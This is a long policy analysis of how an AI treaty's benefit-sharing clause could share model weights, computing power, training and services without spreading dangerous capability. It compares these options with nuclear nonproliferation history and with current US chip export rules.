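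But the recipient would have the machines. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors in their physical possession, and the makers generally do not promise to stop such attacks. A state could put far more money and equipment into the attempt than a university laboratory. Guards or cameras might deter it, but they would have to work for as long as the weights remained dangerous. Seals on AI chips would be less useful than seals on uranium containers, which alert inspectors while there may still be time to act, because the weights could be in several countries before anyone noticed a broken seal.

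Two other designs don't rely on a sealed chip. One uses homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it. The recipient would hold an encrypted model, but only the supplier could prepare questions for it. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

The other design splits the model: the recipient runs most of it, and the supplier keeps a few essential parts on its own machines. The two sides must exchange data for every word the model produces, which makes the model slow. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how much the supplier would have to withhold. The design is also close to hosted access, because the model stops working when the connection fails.

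### Theft from a recipient

Model weights could be stolen even from a recipient that honours the agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, summarises a five-level scale of protection for model weights from RAND, an American research institute. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while the fifth level is meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, and that the top two might require help from national intelligence agencies. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but many recipients under a benefit-sharing clause would start with less money and fewer specialists than those companies.

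Each new site that holds the weights adds to the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one data centre, and that the risks are independent. If only the supplier holds the weights, at one site, the chance of a theft over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. If ten recipients also hold copies, at one site each, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁵, or about 67 percent. Real risks are not equal or independent, but a thief can choose the weakest site. Sharing adds little risk if the supplier's own security is so poor that any serious thief could already get in.

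Nuclear technology has been stolen even from a trusted country, the Netherlands, which was a close American ally and did not want nuclear weapons to spread. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, whose network later supplied Iran, worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served a British, Dutch and West German enrichment project. He copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan still needed years and a worldwide buying operation to turn the designs into a working plant, whereas someone who steals an AI model needs only chips to run it.

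### One government or everyone

Governments have options between keeping weights secret and publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a more graduated approach to open-weight release, although it describes the protections developers can build into a model as early-stage and technically demanding. A supplier under a treaty would have roughly these options.

| | Public release | Readable weights for one government | Sealed weights for one government |
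|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run the model | Anyone with the machines | The recipient, and anyone who gets a copy from it | The recipient, while the seal holds |
| Whether the supplier can stop it | No | No | Yes, if the chips need a renewable licence |
| Whether the recipient can retrain it | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the supplier allows |
| Whether it rewards joining a treaty | No, since outsiders get it too | Yes | Yes |

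Public release has advantages not listed in the table. Independent researchers can look for faults in the model, and defenders everywhere can use it. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights, partly for these reasons. But public release is a poor incentive to join a treaty, because a state can download the model without accepting any limits.

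Giving readable weights to one government is less cautious than it looks. If the recipient is careful, far fewer people can misuse the model than after a public release. But if someone steals a copy, they may keep it to themselves, leaving criminals or a hostile state with the model while most defenders don't have it.

A supplier could therefore ask whether it would publish the model after experts had retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. If so, it can share the weights with little concern about theft, and a seal would mainly protect its commercial interests and leverage. It should still leave a safety margin, since later training methods may get more out of the same weights. If the supplier would not publish the retrained model, safety depends on the seal, and nobody has publicly shown that one can withstand a determined state. The seal might not have to last long, since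 open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed ones after four to seven months in the UK AI Security Institute's latest comparison. But it would have to hold for years if the model had a capability that no developer was about to publish.

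## Sharing computing power for approved uses only

A supplier that will not release a model's weights could share computing power instead and limit what the recipient does with it. Computing power suits recipients because they can use it for their own purposes, from flood forecasting to a medical assistant in a local language. It is also less permanent than most industrial aid. AI chips usually last only a few years, whereas India used the CIRUS reactor for fifty. The chips' short life is one reason Scher and colleagues would approve sales of chips to treaty members more readily than sales of the machines that make them.

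The chips that run a medical assistant can also train a dangerous model. A supplier or treaty body can hold recipients to approved uses only if it can see what the chips are doing and stop them. Whether it can do either depends first on where the chips are and who operates them.

### Four ways to share computing power

| Form | Who can see the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to the recipient | The recipient, and inspectors if it has agreed to admit them | The recipient. The supplier can only withhold support and later shipments |
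| Jointly owned cluster | The operator, and other members if the rules allow | The governing board, or the host government by force |
| Raw cloud rental | The customer. The supplier sees the account, the number of chips, and their power and network use | The supplier, at once |
| Managed platform | The customer and, in much more detail, the supplier | The supplier, job by job if it wishes |

In a raw rental, the customer controls remote machines almost as if it owned them and installs its own software. A managed platform supplies ready-made tools that the customer uses to build applications. Dennis and colleagues say raw rentals suit skilled teams working on new designs, while managed platforms suit most others, who would rather not manage hardware. The supplier can also limit a platform to approved models and methods, so it does not have to work out afterwards what the customer did.

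Joint clusters have precedents in public research computing, such as the European Union's EuroHPC programme, although Dennis and colleagues note that such schemes mostly serve rich countries. If the members fell out, the cluster's location would probably matter more than their ownership shares. A cluster in a neutral country is safer from seizure, but a recipient may not want its health service to depend on machines that a foreign board can switch off.

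Some treaty proposals offer chip shipments as the main reward for joining. Belfield suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states whose AI regulation has been inspected could import the most advanced chips. He thinks suppliers could enforce it because few firms are involved in making the chips. Many steps in the process have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods.

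### How fast 1,000 chips reach a treaty limit

The MIRI draft sets its limits in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. A training run of up to 10²² operations needs no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans larger runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

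To find how long a cluster needs to reach a limit on operations, divide the limit by three numbers multiplied together: the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose a recipient gets 1,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in a common number format, and that training achieves 40 percent of that speed.

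1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At that rate, the cluster reaches 10²² operations in about seven hours and 10²⁴ in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent use and a less precise number format, which doubles the speed. Under those assumptions, the times fall to about three hours and 12 days.

An aid programme could easily afford a cluster this size. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 1,000 would cost about $31 million. The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site, because 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level.

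Crossing 10²⁴ operations would break the treaty without producing anything close to a frontier model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many operations to train. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, which would take the 1,000 chips 19 months. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better training methods.

Inspectors could not tell from a total count of operations whether a recipient had complied. Over a year of steady work, the cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 12 times the level at which a single training run is banned. All of that could be lawful if the chips were used to answer patients' questions. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish between running a model and training one.

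### Checking the customer

Who is using the chips is the easiest thing to check, and American law has recently gone much further in requiring this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but for several years appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had itself advised that providing computing capacity was a service its rules did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

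In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or certain other places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s.

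Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains how the rule deals with some obvious ways round it. Sites that work as one pool count as one data centre. The rule also covers customers from unlisted countries who train models for a Chinese company. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not say who owns and controls its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew a licence was necessary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner starts to rent them out in a restricted way.

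An AI treaty could copy much of this, but checking who the customer is reveals little about what they use the chips for. On the assumptions used above, 750 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, so a company could stay within the American limit and still exceed the MIRI one. The rule does approve one use. Data centres need no licence for computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users, provided they file an online report. A supplier of compute for hospitals would want better evidence than a report from the operator.

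How well customer checks work also depends on who carries them out. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China makes the buyer responsible for keeping out unauthorised remote users. Under a benefit-sharing clause, the equivalent would be a recipient government policing its own ministries.

### Telling training from use

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips each process some of the data and then exchange their adjustments to the weights, repeatedly. This produces heavy network traffic and regular swings in power use. Chips that serve the public work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. An inspector with power meters and network monitors could often distinguish training from public use without reading any patient's questions.

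Patterns can mislead, so the MIRI draft combines them with other evidence. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Cameras and resident inspectors would watch for undeclared machines. Belfield describes a lighter check, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be doing undeclared work. The check doesn't reveal to the auditor what the chip is working on.

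A supplier could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between chips. To train a model with 100 billion weights, the chips must exchange adjustments many thousands of times, moving about 200 gigabytes each time. A fast data-centre link of 50 gigabytes a second carries that in four seconds, while an ordinary office connection of one-eighth of a gigabyte a second takes almost 27 minutes. The slow link would hardly affect the answer to a patient's question, which is only a few kilobytes.

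The slow links would have to run between groups of chips, because a large model needs several closely connected chips just to answer a question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such "fixed sets" among the tools for a global pause on large training runs. Inspectors could enforce a version of this today by sealing the network equipment. It would become less effective if researchers found ways to train with fewer data exchanges between groups, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research on such methods.

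### Controls inside the chip

Inspectors are expensive, and many states would resent having them in government data centres. Several proposals would build some of the inspectors' checks into the chips.

A location check uses the speed of light to work out the maximum distance to a chip. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away. This can reveal that someone has moved a chip abroad, but not what the chip is doing. In December 2025 Nvidia described software that could report where its chips were, but customers could choose whether to install it, so an owner who wanted to hide a chip's location could decline.

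Expiring licences could stop a model on sealed chips, and short ones could also limit training. A monthly licence would hardly limit training on the 1,000-chip cluster, which can reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. A weekly one would limit a cheating recipient to about a quarter of that before the chips stopped.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check what the chip was asked to do against a set of rules, block forbidden work and give outsiders proof of what the chip had done. The guarantees are flexible because the parties could change the rules, for instance by lowering the limit on training as methods improved.

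Both sides have to trust such a device, but the supplier fears that the recipient will break it open, and the recipient fears a hidden back door that would let the supplier disable its chips or read its data. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build one of two matching processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. They also think that states would eventually need an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chips. They argue that commercial security parts are probably not good enough, because manufacturers rush products to market and buyers cannot easily judge how secure they are.

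In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that chip controls able to resist a competent state would take another two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. Getting new or refitted chips into data centres would take longer still. The estimate assumes that the state would face serious consequences if caught tampering, and a state that no longer cared about being caught would be harder to stop.

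| Measure | What it controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who uses the chips | In force under American export rules |
| Workload patterns | Training disguised as use | Operators can monitor their own sites, but no treaty body does |
| Slow connections | Large training runs | Possible now with inspectors on site, a design if the chip must enforce it |
| Location checks | Chips moved elsewhere | Optional software |
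| Expiring licences | Use after a breach | A design, at the strength a treaty would need |
| Flexible guarantees | The forbidden work itself | A proposal |

For a clause signed soon, approved use would therefore mean either computing on the supplier's machines or inspectors at the recipient's site.

### Work that blurs the line

A recipient could divide a large training run into many small ones. A run just under 10²² operations needs no approval in the MIRI draft, but a hundred of them, each continuing from the last, would bring a model to the banned level. A sensible rule would count all the training that a model and its ancestors had received. Inspectors at a declared site would have a good chance of noticing, because the 1,000 chips would be training almost without pause for a month. A supplier that relied on the recipient's own reports might mistake the runs for a hundred separate, harmless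 projects.

The draft already treats further training of existing models separately. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. Since nobody can recall those models, the draft bans only large modifications, limiting further training to 10²³ operations. The 1,000 chips would reach that limit in less than three days.

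Reinforcement learning is a harder problem. A model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program scores the results. The training software then adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Much of the computing can go into producing the attempts, and its power use resembles that of a model answering questions. The chips that produce attempts also need to exchange less data with one another than chips in ordinary training, so slow connections hinder it less. Inspectors who could read the code would recognise the method easily. A limit on operations would have to include those spent on the attempts, or it might miss most of the computing.

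A recipient could also use its approved cluster to generate synthetic data with a strong model, then train another model on that text, possibly somewhere else. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. If the model uses 100 billion weights, the 10²⁴ operations the cluster performs in 29 days would yield at most five trillion tokens. Real systems are less efficient, so the figure could be several times lower. Even so, the text would be a useful addition to a large training set. Dennis and colleagues say some of the largest known sets contain more than 15 trillion tokens.

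The danger of synthetic data depends on which model generates it. Dennis and colleagues note that good synthetic data requires a powerful AI system. If the supplier approves only models that anyone can download, the cluster lets the recipient generate more text, but only with models it could have obtained anyway. If the supplier installs a frontier model, it also has to guard against distillation, in which the recipient trains its own model on the frontier model's outputs.

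Running an existing model can also cause harm. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this acceptable because existing models did not seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence very much, but that judgement did not cover misuse such as hacking. A rule that permits use and forbids training would not stop a recipient's intelligence service from using a model like GPT-6 Astra to attack a neighbour.

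### If the host government seizes the site

A treaty can restrict a cooperative recipient in many ways, but a host government can expel the inspectors, remove the slow connections and take over the machines. Like a state with enrichment plants, it would then have a breakout time, which here is how long the chips would take to reach the limit on operations. For 1,000 chips and a limit of 10²⁴ operations, this is the 29 days calculated above. A supplier that wanted three months' warning could place only about 320 chips in the country.

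Those figures apply to training a new model. The government could misuse an existing model immediately if it had the weights. A thousand H100s have enough memory to hold about 50 copies of Kimi K3, the largest of the open-weight models mentioned earlier, though running the copies would take up some of that memory.

Scher and colleagues would concentrate chips in declared sites partly so that other members could watch and, if necessary, disable them. Their draft allows for remote shutdown once the technology exists. Expiring licences would also help, because they would stop the chips without anyone having to reach the site. But remote shutdown and expiring licences both depend on hardware held by the government that wants to defeat it. Encrypted weights on sealed chips have the same weakness.

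Seizing chips is still less serious than seizing weights, because the government cannot copy the chips and would have trouble replacing them as they failed or became outdated. The supplier can lose only what it has delivered, and it can reduce that loss by sending chips in small batches, renting out machines in its own territory, or putting a joint cluster in a third country.

### The Gulf chip deals

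The nearest thing to conditional compute sharing today is a set of US arrangements with Gulf states, though those states pay for the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwells. It required both to meet security and reporting conditions.

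In July 2026 the United States went further for the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Emirati government, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and American companies such as Amazon and xAI no longer need licences for AI chips there. The Commerce Department gave reasons that were mostly about the alliance, citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment. Suppliers of nuclear technology often chose their recipients on similar grounds.

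Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends in April 2027 unless the Commerce Department renews it or the two companies become American, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Export-control specialists told the outlet they had never seen such a condition and did not know how a company could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake.

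An earlier American policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was closer to a general benefit-sharing clause. It would have given large clusters to companies and countries that accepted safety and security measures, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The published conditions for the Gulf mostly concern who owns the chips and who may use them, and they set no limit on training. They also cover far more chips than the 1,000-chip example. Even if each Blackwell chip were no faster than an H100, 35,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 hours and the total used to train GPT-4 in about 17 days. If Washington let G42's exemption lapse in April, it could hold up the next shipment, but the chips already in the Emirates would remain.

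## Sharing know-how and trained people

Several of the proposed agreements offer training, because a recipient that gets chips also needs people who can use them. The effects of training can outlast those of chips, even though the supplier hands over no hardware or weights. Chips wear out within a few years, while a trained engineer may work for another forty and teach others. How much danger training adds depends on how much of the skill behind a dangerous technology is learned through practice and not written down.

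### What the bomb designs left out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons relies heavily on tacit knowledge. They wrote that if all the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

Tacit knowledge usually passes from person to person or is rediscovered by trial and error, whereas written knowledge can be copied as a document or file. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives an example from Iran, whose early centrifuges kept flying apart. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the machines with bare hands. At more than 60,000 revolutions a minute, a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a centrifuge and destroy it. Someone from a working plant could have told them to wear gloves, which would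 probably have saved them weeks of work and a number of centrifuges.

MacKenzie gives larger examples from the history of the first atomic bombs in a later version of the argument, in *Knowing Machines*. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Within three years Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of their hardest problems were practical, such as casting explosives into precise shapes without cracks.

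The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for it. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked on the American project. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had, and their leader recalled that they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory, but Britain still needed five years. None of its veterans knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage, and the team filled gaps in the explosive charges with adhesive tape.

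The comparison fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument poorly, because Britain had the experienced people and still took longer. But Britain also had fewer resources, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. Both countries had to produce plutonium at the same time, so the dates don't show how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie concedes that the record cannot support a figure in months or years.

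There is also evidence that documents are enough for part of the job. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from unclassified information. They began in 1964 and had a credible design by 1967. But they never had to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British programmes had most of their trouble with building.

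Manufacturers can also build tacit knowledge into equipment that anyone can buy. The historian Michael Dennis recalls in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, that a now routine method of copying DNA needed a technician with "golden hands" until there were machines to do it. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it. Iraq is an example of the delay. It bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras suited to weapons work but still had no settled bomb design by 1991, which MacKenzie attributes largely to a shortage of skilled people.

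### Iran's students at MIT

In 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began training nuclear engineers for the Shah of Iran's government, which paid more than half a million dollars towards the cost. Bergen reported on student protests at the time in *MIT Student Coalition Attacks Nuclear Training for Iranians*. Some opponents feared that the Shah would use the knowledge to build a weapon.

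The Boston Globe later traced 28 of the programme's 35 graduates, and MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, carried the results in *Iran's Nuclear Vision Initially Glimpsed at Institute* (2007). At least three had spent their careers building Iran's nuclear programme. One of them, Mansour Haj Azim, became deputy director of the country's Atomic Energy Organization, and a much-cited 1992 report named him as supervisor of a suspected weapons site. Iran denied having weapons ambitions. Another graduate ran a research reactor in Tehran. Nearly two-thirds of the graduates were working in the United States, some of them for its nuclear regulator or for defence contractors.

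The students had agreed to work for the Atomic Energy Organization for at least two years. After the 1979 revolution the new government told them it no longer needed them, but in the early 1980s it tried to get them back. It demanded that one graduate return or repay his tuition, but he did not go back.

MIT staff remember what the training covered differently. Kent Hansen, who selected the students in Tehran, told WBUR's *For 2 Key Iran Deal Negotiators, MIT Experiences Created A Helpful Connection* (2015) that the students learned little that would help Iran make bomb material, because the technologies were so different. Edward Mason, who headed the department when the programme began, recalled teaching a course that covered both enrichment and reprocessing. Both may be right, since a lecture course can explain enrichment without teaching anyone to assemble a centrifuge.

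MIT may have contributed more to the leadership of Iran's nuclear programme than to its workshops. Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned a doctorate there outside the special programme, became head of the Atomic Energy Organization in 2009, according to USIP, a US government-funded institute. He had earlier tried to recruit Iranian graduates in America. He negotiated the technical side of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Ernest Moniz, a former MIT professor. People who knew both men thought their shared background helped. A supplier that trains another country's engineers may later find it easier to negotiate with them.

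Carrigan found that almost every country with a successful nuclear programme sent some of its first scientists abroad and then brought them home, and that these countries almost never hired foreigners for important work. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. But plenty of countries that never wanted a bomb also sent physicists abroad. Carrigan's finding therefore suggests that foreign training is useful to a weapons programme, but doesn't show how often training leads to one.

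### What Khan carried to Pakistan

A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges as an employee in Europe. After studying metallurgy in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, he joined an Amsterdam firm in 1972 that was a contractor to the enrichment company URENCO. He later took centrifuge designs from the firm. In 1974, the year of India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help. That autumn his employer sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for about two weeks to translate German documents on a newer centrifuge. The firm took him off centrifuge work in October 1975, and he left for Pakistan in December.

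Khan also left knowing which European companies made centrifuge parts. He had not run an enrichment plant, and after he left he wrote to a former Dutch colleague with technical questions. Pakistan first enriched a little uranium in 1978 and needed several more years to produce weapons-grade material in quantity. His case therefore partly shows the value of stolen documents. But he could also judge which drawings mattered, find the suppliers and direct other engineers, which a spy without his training would have struggled to do.

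Khan later promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Michael Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. Even with all the equipment, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills.

### Hymans on management

The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks this emphasis on imported skill is misplaced. In *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency* (2012), he argues that a project runs well when the scientists and technicians who do the daily work are well motivated, which depends mainly on how the state manages them.

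His central evidence appears in a review of his book by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. All seven countries that began trying to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in an average of seven years. Although technology had become easier to obtain, only three of the ten that tried from 1970 onwards had succeeded, and the average time had risen to 17 years.

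Hymans attributes this mostly to rulers interfering with their experts. He told Keck (2012), in *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, that Iraq's scientists split into factions and cared more about seeming to make progress than about making it. China's bomb project protected its staff from politics until the Cultural Revolution. According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013), the project's manager, Nie Rongzhen, was also a gifted organiser who was free to use his skill.

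Hymans also argues that foreign contact can restrain a weapons programme. Yugoslavia's scientists valued the connections they had made through Atoms for Peace and feared that exposure of a bomb project would cut them off from colleagues abroad. Their reluctance was a key reason Tito's plans failed.

Stricter export controls followed soon after the NPT came into force in 1970, so bad management is not the only possible reason later programmes did worse. Hymans accepts that controls had some effect. In the roundtable, Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other explanations, and another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, was not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures. The Iraqi case could support either side, because a badly run programme will also have trouble training and keeping skilled people.

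Hymans says a well-run project can benefit greatly from foreign skill, and gives the Manhattan Project as his example. If he is right, a supplier should worry more about training people for a capable government that might change its intentions than for a chaotic dictatorship. That is awkward for benefit sharing, because capable governments are also the most likely to use training to improve public services.

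### Which AI skills carry the most danger

Training people in AI could mean anything from a one-week course for civil servants to several years in a laboratory that builds frontier models. The skills below are listed roughly from least to most dangerous.

| Skill | What it could add to a dangerous project | Where people would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Using models | Little beyond what the model already allows | Capacity-building courses |
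| Running data centres | The ability to keep a cluster working after the supplier leaves | Technical courses, or work in a data centre |
| Evaluating safety | Ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities | Advanced courses, testing institutes or joint laboratories |
| Adapting models | The ability to remove refusals or strengthen a dangerous skill | Advanced courses or joint laboratories |
| Training frontier models | The ability to build a more capable system | Joint laboratories and leading companies |

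The middle of this ranking is debatable. Someone who tests models for help with biological weapons may learn more dangerous information than someone who adapts a model to a local language. Adapting models is also widely taught, with free software and online guides, so a course adds little to what a determined person could learn alone, and the danger of misuse comes mainly from having the weights.

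Frontier training is different because much of the relevant experience comes from large, expensive runs. Chips fail, training becomes unstable, and methods that worked on a small model may not work on a large one. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Engineers who have been through this can recognise a failing run early, as an experienced bomb designer can judge whether a small change matters. Meta published its engineers' logbook, so some of this experience is now in writing, and standard software now handles many faults that once needed an expert.

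A typical capacity-building programme would teach people to use models and perhaps to adapt them or run the machines, which is nearly all a health ministry needs. People placed in a joint laboratory would learn whatever the laboratory does. If it only tests models, they will become good testers, but if it builds frontier models and lets all its members take part, they can learn the most dangerous skill in the table.

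They would also learn secrets that companies don't publish but that a researcher can take home in one sentence, such as which mixture of training data works best. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of about seven. If a researcher brought home another improvement of that size, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would otherwise take about 7 × 10²⁴, which is more than went into DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

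### How AI skill has spread

Scher and colleagues estimate that "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to contribute to the frontier research their treaty would restrict. A few dozen returning staff could therefore matter a great deal to a country with almost no such researchers, but less to one that already has a frontier industry or is close to having one. Dennis and colleagues, the GovAI group, noted in January 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the UAE were also pursuing frontier AI.

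In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. The figures don't measure how much that quarter contributed to DeepSeek's work. They do suggest that a large country with strong universities can build a frontier team mainly at home, but few likely recipients of a benefit-sharing clause resemble China.

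Moves between companies are better evidence of how much a few experienced people can do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main rivals. In April 2023, three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris. Five months later, it released its first model, which anyone could download. The model was small and far less capable than the best of the time, but no nuclear programme has gone from a few founders to a working product that quickly.

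Mistral's three founders also raised more than €100 million within weeks, and they could rent chips and hire from among many local engineers. They would have achieved much less in a country without money or chips. Training therefore adds most to the danger when a clause also supplies compute. Human experience may also become less valuable if AI systems take over more of the research.

### Limits on staff, and what they can achieve

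A joint laboratory could divide its work so that no visiting researcher learns the whole process. Los Alamos offers some evidence that this helps. The British there worked in many divisions but not on every part of the bomb, and their lack of experience in areas such as plutonium casting caused real difficulties for Britain's own bomb programme. The French scientists in the Manhattan Project worked on producing bomb material, not on weapon design. Britain still tested a bomb in 1952, and France did so in 1960. Fuchs, who was also in the British mission, worked on the core of the plutonium bomb and so could give the Soviet Union some of the bomb's most important secrets. Dividing the work of an AI laboratory would also make it harder for staff to spot safety problems that involve more than one team.

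Restricted roles depend on managers enforcing them every day. Khan was a metallurgist at a contractor, but his employer gave him access to secret documents because it needed a translator. Similarly, a visiting safety tester at an AI laboratory might end up helping with a training run if the team was short-staffed. Access controls on code and data would help, but they would not stop colleagues from sharing know-how in conversation.

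Exit terms could require staff to wait before joining another developer. Some AI companies already use such terms, although California law bars most of them. A delay is more useful in AI than it was in nuclear weapons, because AI methods go out of date. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a researcher who waits a year returns with methods that need about three times as much computing power as the newest ones. But the old methods still work, so if a model was dangerous when the researcher left, a government with enough chips could build one like it. A supplier would also struggle to enforce a contract against someone whose government wanted the work done.

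Scher and colleagues would check compliance with their research ban through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Carrigan similarly urged states in 2007 to tell the IAEA who was going where for nuclear training. Interviews might reveal that several former laboratory members had stopped publishing and moved to the same military institute. Keeping track of everyone would be harder. The Globe failed to find seven of MIT's 35 graduates. A treaty body that lost track of the same share of 10,000 AI researchers would lose 2,000, though it should do better than a newspaper because it could require employers and governments to report.

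These limits can delay the misuse of skills or help outsiders notice it, but none can make a trained person forget. Giving trainees good alternatives may do more to prevent misuse. Most of MIT's Iranian graduates stayed out of Iran's programme because they had careers and lives elsewhere, and Yugoslavia's scientists had reputations to protect. A supplier could offer AI trainees jobs and residence, but if most of them accepted, the recipient would not get the skilled people it had hoped for.

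The supplier has the most control before it trains anyone, when it decides what to teach and whom to admit. Courses in using and adapting models add little danger on their own, and a supplier can offer them widely. A placement in a laboratory that trains frontier models is closer to the help with uranium enrichment that did most to spread nuclear weapons. A joint laboratory could keep recipients' staff away from frontier training, but they would then learn little that a good advanced course could not teach them.

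## Sharing outputs and services instead

Chips, weights and experience of frontier training all help a recipient make or alter AI systems itself. A supplier could keep these and share only what they produce. Nuclear suppliers have long had a similar choice, because hospitals can use radioactive isotopes and factories can run on nuclear electricity in countries that don't know how to enrich uranium.

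The table orders the main options by how much AI capability each one passes on directly, starting with the least.

| Option | What the recipient gets | What it cannot do | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds for any purpose | Learn anything about AI from the payment itself | Chips and staff that the money buys |
| Finished products | Medicines, seeds and other goods designed with AI | Use the AI that designed them | The design of the product, and sometimes how to make it |
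| Single-purpose applications | A tool for one job | Get help with other jobs | A general model's other skills, if the tool is built on one |
| Hosted access | Answers from a general model | Copy or retrain the model | Dangerous answers, and text for training another model |

### Money and the Windfall Clause

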